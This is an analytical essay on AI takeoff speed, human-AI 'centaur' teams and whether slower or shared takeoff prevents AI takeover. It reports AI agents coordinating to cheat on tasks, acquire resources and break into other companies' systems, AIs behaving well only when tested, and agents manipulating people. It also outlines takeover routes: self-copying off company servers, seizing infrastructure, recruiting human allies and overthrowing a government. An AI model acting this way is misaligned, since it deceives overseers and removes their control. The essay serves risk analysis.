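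### What happened in chess

Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beat them all. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. By 2003 he could only draw his matches against two programs running on servers anyone could buy.

In 1998 Kasparov launched what he called "Advanced Chess" in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice, according to a passage quoted in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010). A month earlier Kasparov had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation. No computer played alone in León, so the match is evidence only that AI can reduce differences in skill between people.

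The better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four chess programs, and in the final they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, an unaided player with that deficit should score about 0.3% of the points.

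The amateurs also did better than the strongest hardware. Two entries used Hydra, a chess machine with special chips and up to 32 processors, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reprints Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, strong humans who had machines and a worse process.

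The human share of the work soon shrank. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes the winner of the second tournament, in April 2006, as a team "driven by the program Hydra". In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first of 112 entrants in the stage before the finals, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). People still decided some games that year. In *Freestyle report + annotated games*, the player Alkelele analyses several from March 2007 in which the "human touch" was crucial, though Alkelele chose them for that reason.

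A few short tournaments with unequal hardware can't show exactly when the change happened, but one common estimate is that the best teams stayed slightly ahead until about 2014. Human help remained valuable long after humans had lost their superiority, for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory and perhaps for seventeen. The centaur period lasted longer than the contest between people and machines, which Kasparov summarized as "a few years of struggle for supremacy. Then, game over" (quoted in the review *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*).

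Some people think the centaur period in chess hasn't ended. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and can use engines. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* asked for clear evidence that people no longer matter in chess. A second argued that a human with an engine can't be worse than the engine, since the human can always play the move it suggests. A third replied that the evidence for human superiority was old, including an interview from 2016, and that published engine ratings come from tournaments with equal hardware limits. They guessed that spending $1 million on extra compute would now improve play more than adding a top human.

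Under the budget test, that would put correspondence chess in the AI period, even if a strong player occasionally finds a better move. The dispute is hard to settle because draws are so common. If both sides play almost perfectly, a small human contribution won't show up in the results.

### Why the freedom to agree doesn't protect the team

A human can always accept the engine's move, so the team could do at least as well as the engine alone. Whether it does depends on how the human decides when to disagree. Another comment under *Cyborg Periods* gives the hypothetical example of a person whose advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases and who can't reliably identify the other 0.1%.

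Suppose the team makes 1,000 decisions and the person has the better idea in one of them. The person recognises that case 90% of the time, but also wrongly prefers their own idea in 5% of the other 999. On average, they will overrule the AI about 50 times when it is right and 0.9 times when it is wrong. If a correct override helps as much as a mistaken one hurts, the team does much worse than the AI alone. To break even, the person would have to wrongly prefer their own idea in fewer than one case in a thousand.

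People could avoid this by never overruling the AI, but then they would contribute nothing. They may also slow the work down. If an AI works through 1,000 steps in an hour and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, the checking takes almost 167 hours. This delay hardly matters in correspondence chess, where each player has days to move. In a race between AI companies, it could matter more than the occasional mistake a person catches.

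To remain useful, an engine-assisted player must therefore know something the engine doesn't and also know when that knowledge applies. Cramton and Stephen seem to have been good at this in 2005. According to Kasparov, their skill was in getting their computers to look very deeply into particular positions, which meant they were directing the computers' analysis rather than replacing it.

### The ceiling set by human tasks

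Necessity is harder to observe than performance, but its effect is easier to calculate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. Let r(i) be the amount of work on task i, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is between 0 and 1. Research output is then

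R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Now suppose a company has unlimited compute for running AI researchers. Since the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero and stop limiting the total. The L human researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−α) of their labour. Putting this into the formula gives the highest possible output:

R_max = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

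If L is 1, this is the multiple of what the staff could produce with no automation at all:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | About 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | About 134,000 |

When σ is 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the only gain comes from people concentrating on what AI can't do. Binder's estimate of twentyfold growth with people still doing one task in twenty fits this case. When σ is higher, a company can make up for scarce human work with far more automated work, such as by running many extra tests when nobody has time to think about which ones to run. Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 from an economic model by Epoch AI and allows a range from 0 to 0.83.

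These ceilings can limit what even an enormous amount of AI labour achieves. Suppose a company's AI researchers can do 10,000 times as much work as its human staff, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million would mean for a company with 2,000 researchers. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, research output rises only 99-fold. Duplicated effort further reduces the effect on progress. If λ is 0.6, as in an earlier example, 99 times the research output makes progress about 16 times as fast, compared with about 250 times if AI could do every task.

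If people remained necessary for a tenth of the work, takeoff would be much slower than with full automation, but research would still go many times faster than it does today. With σ at 0, the same tenth would limit the speed-up to only about fourfold. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research.

The formula also assumes that every researcher can move to whatever work is left for humans. If that work requires judgement that only one employee in ten has, L is effectively a tenth as large, and so is the ceiling.

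How long the ceiling matters depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli estimates this rate from METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, a company would go from 90% to 99% automation in about eleven months. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to software, so the same change would take about two years if compute stopped growing.

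If σ is 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 10,000 during those eleven months. People would still be necessary, and someone surveying the company might well describe it as a team of humans and AIs. But human work would have stopped being the main limit on the company's speed long before the last human task disappeared.

Tadepalli finds that a software-driven explosion with a fixed stock of chips requires two quantities to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles: the ceiling set by human tasks, and efficiency, meaning the amount of AI research each unit of compute can do. In the central estimate, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times for each doubling of effort. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37%, only the human-task condition fails in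 7%, and both fail in 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

This is fairly strong evidence against relying on necessary human work to stop the loop, but only if longer tasks are also more difficult, which may not be true. METR's tasks have clear goals and measurable results, and the last part of research left to people may be choosing the goals. If 5% of the work resists automation however long a task AI can complete, the ceiling stays at 20 for σ = 0 or 400 for σ = 0.5. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and it doesn't cover what would happen after full automation because its human share never reaches zero.

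Recent figures from Anthropic allow a rough check on the formula. Cotra estimated that AI had multiplied research labour there by about 4 to 9. With σ at 0.5, that is possible only if AI did at least half to two-thirds of the tasks. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, and if AI did only that share, the multiple could be at most 1.8. The two figures are compatible if AI also does much of the work it doesn't lead. Otherwise, either Cotra's estimate is too high or research tasks substitute for one another more easily than assumed.

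### Trials of people, AI and both together

An experiment can compare human-AI teams to AI alone more fairly than a chess tournament can, by giving the same tasks to people, to an AI system and to people using that system. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone.

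The average combines gains and losses. Teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, but did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

This suggests that the centaur period in an ordinary decision task ends at about the time the AI overtakes its human partner, far sooner than it did in chess. But in most of the experiments a person simply saw the AI's suggestion and then decided, whereas the freestyle players had practised with their programs and worked out their own methods. Teams also did better at creating something than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation tasks. The AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026,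 so the meta-analysis is more useful for understanding how people combine advice than for identifying which tasks they are still better at.

Later medical trials found the same problem with language models. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly above the 74% for those using ordinary references, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

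In a second trial, in 2025, Goh's group tested 92 doctors on how to manage a patient's care, where there is often no single right answer. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

People without medical training lost far more. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked to the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out details the model needed or didn't use its correct suggestions.

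Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 used a more realistic task. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the doctors, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

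Microsoft compared AI with doctors, not with human-AI teams, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would improve the system's results. But its results do limit how much a doctor could add. If their errors were unrelated and the team always chose the right answer when either had it, the team would score about 89% on the hard cases. If the doctor instead followed their own judgement in a random fifth of cases, the score would fall to about 74%. A specialist might contribute more than the generalists in the study. Still, a doctor can help only if the team has a good way of deciding whether to rely on the doctor or the AI, and the earlier trials suggest that doctors don't have one.

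### Mathematics with and without a guide

Mathematics has moved through its periods unusually fast. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model had solved six of ten new research problems in a test called First Proof, fewer than top mathematicians could be expected to solve. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

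People contributed little to those results, mainly by choosing the questions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it succeeded on about 9% of them. People also found a sign error the next day, which led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers. But about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, so people weren't the only safeguard against errors.

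The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later had a different division of labour. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement by Alpöge, a mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

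Alpöge wrote that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. Claude then took over more and more of the work. It made a crucial suggestion about how many times to repeat a certain construction, and Alpöge expected the answer to amaze other mathematicians. He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof relied on, and wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

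In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. An exceptionally talented mathematician had to direct it, and he did more than ask it to solve the problem.

An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had challenged an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 unsuccessful ideas and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American. Claude didn't find a proof, but it improved a longstanding bound on a related problem.

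Claude's failure with encouragement and success with an expert's help are consistent with Marcus's view, but two attempts don't make a controlled experiment. OpenAI's related result appeared between them, and the later attempt may have used a better model. Marcus may also be right about November 2026 but wrong within a few months. If the expert mainly helped by suggesting a promising analogy, developers can try to get the same effect by having the AI explore many more analogies, and OpenAI's 4,000 prompts suggest that this is cheap.

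People mattered much less in checking the proof, which consists of 175,187 files in the proof-checking language Lean, about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, all finished without errors the day after the announcement. People still had to confirm that the five final theorems state what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Understanding the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, already runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen steps without a full proof.

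Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expects humans to have a different lasting role. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he thinks mathematicians will have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for. That role could last indefinitely without slowing AI, because a machine can keep producing correct proofs without anyone deciding whether they matter.

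### Office work and software

Much office work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which six recent models attempted tasks from its own research and other work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

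How the models failed matters more to the centaur argument than their scores. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An AI with that preference can't replace the person who decides whether a result is good enough, so people still seem necessary for this work. However, Epoch AI didn't test a group of staff working with the models, so the test can't show how much better a team would be than either alone.

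In programming, human-AI teams became clearly useful only recently. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. For these experts, programming had not yet entered the centaur period.

By 2026 AI's effect on output was large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise, which makes a collapse in quality unlikely. However, developers under such an order might split their work into smaller changes, which would exaggerate the gain.

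Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match. If the time formula from the discussion of physical projects applies here, a 2.8-fold speedup in coding and a 1.3-fold speedup in releases imply that about 64% of the work behind a release is something other than coding. Even instant coding would then make releases no more than about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of their range, but it is a reason not to infer the pace of finished products from the amount of code.

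Both studies of output compare people using AI with people using less of it or none. Neither includes AI working alone, so they show that teams outperform unaided programmers but not how much worse the AI would do by itself. Humans may be needed to review code and decide what to release, or companies may not have handed that work to AI yet.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei said on a podcast that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He cited chess, where 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking an AI's moves could beat any human or machine, until machines overtook such teams. Amodei runs a company that sells AI for programming, and chess doesn't fit his prediction well, because people remained useful for years after the best machine had beaten the world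 champion. But AI is improving much faster now, so the chess timetable may not apply.

Ten months later, the centaur period in software has not ended, but that is too little time to prove him wrong. He may also be right about coding and wrong about the rest of the job. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* agrees with him that going from 90% to 100% of code written by AI makes a big difference to productivity, because the last 10% is a bottleneck. It adds that engineers can then move to higher-level tasks. These include deciding what is worth building and whether a result is good enough, and Epoch AI's staff found the models worst at this kind of judgement. A company that automated all its coding but not this judgement would soon have more code than its people could assess.

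## Whether a slower or shared takeoff prevents a takeover

Even if factories take years to build, rivals stay only months behind and AI research still needs people, an AI or a small group might be able to seize control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the speed of takeoff, its concentration in one project and feedback from AI into AI research as separate matters. His argument for worrying about AI doesn't require all of them. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

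| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
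| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises gives about 5%, though he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. None of the premises mentions an intelligence explosion or a dominant project. The fifth premise counts power-seeking "in aggregate", so it can come true through many systems that each gain some power.

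A slower or shared takeoff mainly affects the fifth premise, because it gives people more chances to correct mistakes. If it halved that premise's probability to 20% and changed nothing else, the product of all the premises' probabilities would fall to 2.6%. Extra time for research might also make the third premise less likely.

Some critics see this kind of argument as a retreat. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses the claim that the case for existential risk has shifted away from an extremely fast explosion inside a single "seed AI". Carlsmith sees some drift but thinks the core argument is still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reason to take power from people if their objectives were wrong.

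### Taking control of what already exists

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three ways an AI might overcome a country's armed forces. The AI could manufacture its own weapons, take control of weapons the military already has, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down. The time needed to build new factories could delay only manufacturing, and an AI could avoid that delay by using existing automated plants or persuading people to do the work.

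Steckler thinks they would probably fail for other reasons. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of their equipment, which isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He also doubts that the military will soon hand its weapons over to AI, given that its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

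This is a strong case against conquest by hacking, but it is weaker against an AI that works through people. Coup plotters usually need most army units to stay in their barracks while it is unclear who is in charge, and they rarely defeat the whole army. A tank that an AI can't hack is of limited use if its crew doesn't know whose orders to follow. Christiano described something similar in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He said an AI could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it.

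The Spanish conquest of Mexico, which Kokotajlo has used as a precedent, shows how much a small force can do with other people's resources. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and held the Aztec capital two years later. Most of the fighters on his side were local enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox also killed much of the population, so the case is poor evidence of what cunning alone can achieve.

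Steckler argues more broadly that a takeover needs many unlikely events to happen together. This is right for any single plan, but an AI could choose among several. Suppose each of his three routes takes four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Each route would then have about a 6% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18%.

An AI might also wait. Steckler quotes Cotra's view that agents could gradually take over the running of an AI company, while governments and militaries come to depend on the systems it makes. Steckler is probably right that armed forces won't become that dependent within a year or two. Over twenty years it is much more plausible, and by then people may have built the robot factories themselves. Slow construction rules out a quick takeover that relies on new machines, but it doesn't prevent an AI from taking over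 later with machines that people built and trusted.

### More actors and more AI systems

Leakage makes a lasting monopoly harder, but it also increases the number of people and organisations that could misuse a dangerous system or lose control of it. Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of losing control in a given year, and a system that gets loose succeeds in taking over with probability s. The yearly risk is then

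1 − (1 − ps)^n

With one actor, p = 2% and no defence (s = 1), the risk is 2%. With twenty such actors, it is 33%. For twenty actors to be as safe as one, s has to fall to about 0.05. It might fall that far, because the other nineteen could use their own AI systems for defence, but this works only if those systems act in their owners' interests.

The formula also assumes that systems fail independently, which leakage makes less likely. A stolen model is an exact copy, so it has the same hidden flaws as the original. Distillation might also pass on some of those flaws. Independent discovery would produce more variety, although companies that train models in similar ways may make similar mistakes. If most of the defenders' systems share a flaw with the attacker, having many systems offers little protection.

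Other AI systems might cooperate with one that attempts a takeover. Two systems built by rival companies could each gain more by dividing control between them than by helping their owners. But each would have to trust the other to keep its promises, and either could reveal the plan to people in return for a reward. These obstacles are smaller among copies of one model, which have the same goals and can predict one another well.

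Events in 2026 give some evidence about copies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and later broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with one of the investigators, under the heading "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

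The incident shows that AI agents can organise against their developer's limits. The agents all belonged to one company, so it does not show that rival companies' systems would join forces, but it still weakens the idea that many AI systems would automatically check one another.

Whether cooperation among AI systems would be bad for people depends on the systems' goals. In their conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumbered, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. If future systems are as well disposed towards people as today's seem to be, a coalition of them might protect people against the rare system that is not. Nobody knows whether AIs would continue to behave well once people could no longer punish or retrain them.

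A single dominant AI has no rival to restrain it, while many AIs may be impossible to keep track of. Mowshowitz discusses this choice between two bad options in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*.

### Using the centaur period

Narayanan makes the best case that people's continued involvement would keep AI under control. In a September 2026 note, he predicts that AI will take over every task that people understand well enough to specify and leave them the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing. He thinks people don't have to check every task, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points and society invests adequately in understanding and controlling AI.

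Companies that fear their competitors have a reason not to meet those conditions, because each point of oversight adds delay. Narayanan accepts that the balance could break if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop. He thinks regulators should target that loop, which he considers a more important and workable target than training compute.

In his lectures, Christiano pointed out that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A company could therefore have people oversee every important step and still approve a system that behaves well only when observed.

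The centaur argument is also weaker if a rogue AI can recruit human partners, which it might do by paying people, deceiving them or offering them power. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention an incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. An AI with human helpers would have some of the advantages of a centaur, though each helper could expose it.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, took a much more urgent view than most critics of fast takeoff. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year at closer to 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz summarises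 Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can.

If a takeover requires superintelligence, the 10% and one-in-three figures together imply that, if superintelligence arrives within the year, the chance of a takeover in that same year is about 30%. Christiano's own estimate may be higher, since his 10% seems to allow for some chance that developers slow down.

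Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario he described:

1. The automation of AI research leads to an intelligence explosion inside a leading company.
2. A swarm of the company's own agents gains effective control of the company.
3. The agents copy themselves to computers outside it.
4. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet.
5. They overthrow the American government.

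No step in this sequence requires a new factory. It could happen while several companies are equally advanced, since the agents need to control only one of them at the start, and people may still be doing useful work at that company. The scenario does require an explosion in AI capabilities that limits on compute and experiments don't stop. Its last step is also open to Steckler's objection that controlling the internet isn't the same as controlling an army.

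Christiano wants companies to secure their models and research secrets before they improve their training algorithms any further, because he expects them to need to slow down later. After a theft, slowing down would give a rival state the lead. According to Gibbs, Christiano told his audience in Toronto that this was among the most likely routes to disaster.

He considers present security very poor. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their algorithmic work. Fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within twelve months at one in three, so a company that started fixing its security today and kept improving its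 algorithms might finish too late.

A pause could use up the leader's advantage. Estimates of the American lead over China range from six to nine months, about as long as the repairs might take. How much of the lead would disappear depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If Chinese companies mostly copy American ones, they would slow down when the American companies did. If they make most of their own advances, they would catch up in algorithms but still have far fewer chips. Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

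Much of this position is compatible with what Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, wrote in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano's slow takeoff still ended with world output doubling within a year. Growth that fast is dangerous even if a slower phase comes first.

He also didn't think gradual change was safe. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described people handing more and more of society to AI systems they don't understand, until many of these systems fail at once and people can't regain control. No single AI takes the world by surprise in that scenario, but it differs from a fast takeoff mainly in its timing.

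Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, so he has no solution that only needs more time to apply. The companies hope AI systems will find a better approach during the intelligence explosion.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most concrete obstacle to dominating the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it increased the state's military power too quickly for rivals to match and also stopped other nuclear powers from retaliating.

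In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to undermine an opponent's nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, disable the networks that control them, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive.

Submarines make it especially hard to destroy a nuclear arsenal in a single strike. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.5% chance for each. However, the chances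 would not be independent if a new way of seeing through water exposed all the submarines together.

The attacker also can't test a first strike, or a computer virus meant to paralyse a command network, on the real target. Planners can use replicas, as Israel reportedly did when it tested the Stuxnet virus on centrifuges like those in Iran. But a replica includes only what the planners already know about, and they could lose several cities if they make a single mistake. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe and act on an AI system's claim to have located every Chinese weapon.

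These are good reasons to doubt that a state with a lead in AI could dictate to nuclear powers, but they apply much less to an AI that has escaped human control. Deterrence works by threatening something the opponent values, and copies of an AI spread across data centres in many countries have no cities to lose. They would still need chips and electricity, which a nuclear war would destroy, so they would have reason to avoid one. But an AI that took over a government from the inside would gain its arsenal, and other countries could not easily tell when to retaliate or against whom.

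Deterrence could also make a slower race more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that sees its rival approaching an unbeatable weapon has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres. The state would have plenty of time to attack if the takeoff lasted three years, but none if it happened within weeks.

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the race because they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections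 that raise this confidence could be enough to prevent a race. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about the speed of takeoff, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty on mutual restraint.

### Time to notice and respond

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, they are vulnerable for a time even in a gradual takeoff. A rival's physical preparations help threatened states because they are visible. Other states would notice an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile defence system, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing satellite images it already had.

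The incidents at OpenAI give an idea of how long it takes to notice a software problem. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and attacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incidents were much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues are among the harshest critics of AI companies, but the dates alone are worrying. Outsiders took two to three months to learn what had happened, and Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months.

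A delay of several years would allow time for investigations, new laws and repairs, and several failures might teach people what to watch for. Steckler thinks the world would become more alert during the years needed to overcome physical bottlenecks. He advises concentrating on poorly controlled AI in military settings, because many remedies for that problem would also reduce the risk of a takeover, and officials are more likely to accept them.

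Societal resilience is a way to prepare without knowing which forecast is right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND, in its strategy, also wants the United States to prepare society for disruption, draw up emergency plans for crises and develop technology to verify possible agreements, since nobody knows how the next phase will go.

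Resilience helps against many actors at once. A hospital that can work without its computer network is safer from criminals, foreign states and rogue AI. Resilience also reduces what an attacker could seize or disable. But Carlsmith notes that AI differs from other technological hazards such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI seeking power would look for whatever the emergency plans had missed.

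### Whether the explosion is the right question

Smith says that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. He sets METR's findings and Patel's analogy with mathematics against work by several doubters. Naam argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each step has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

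If the doubters are right, superintelligence will come later, but a delay alone doesn't give people control over it. Smith doubts a fast takeoff but still expects AI to be immensely powerful by 2040. On this point his view is consistent with Carlsmith's argument that the danger comes from powerful systems with the wrong objectives, however gradually they appear.

A slower takeoff also leaves people exposed to risky systems for longer. Suppose a fast takeoff lasts one year and carries a 20% risk of losing control, while a slow one lasts ten years and carries a 3% risk each year. The slow takeoff is then more dangerous, with a total risk of 26%. If people use the time to halve the yearly risk every two years, the total falls to about 11%. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would leave them almost no time to reduce the risk.
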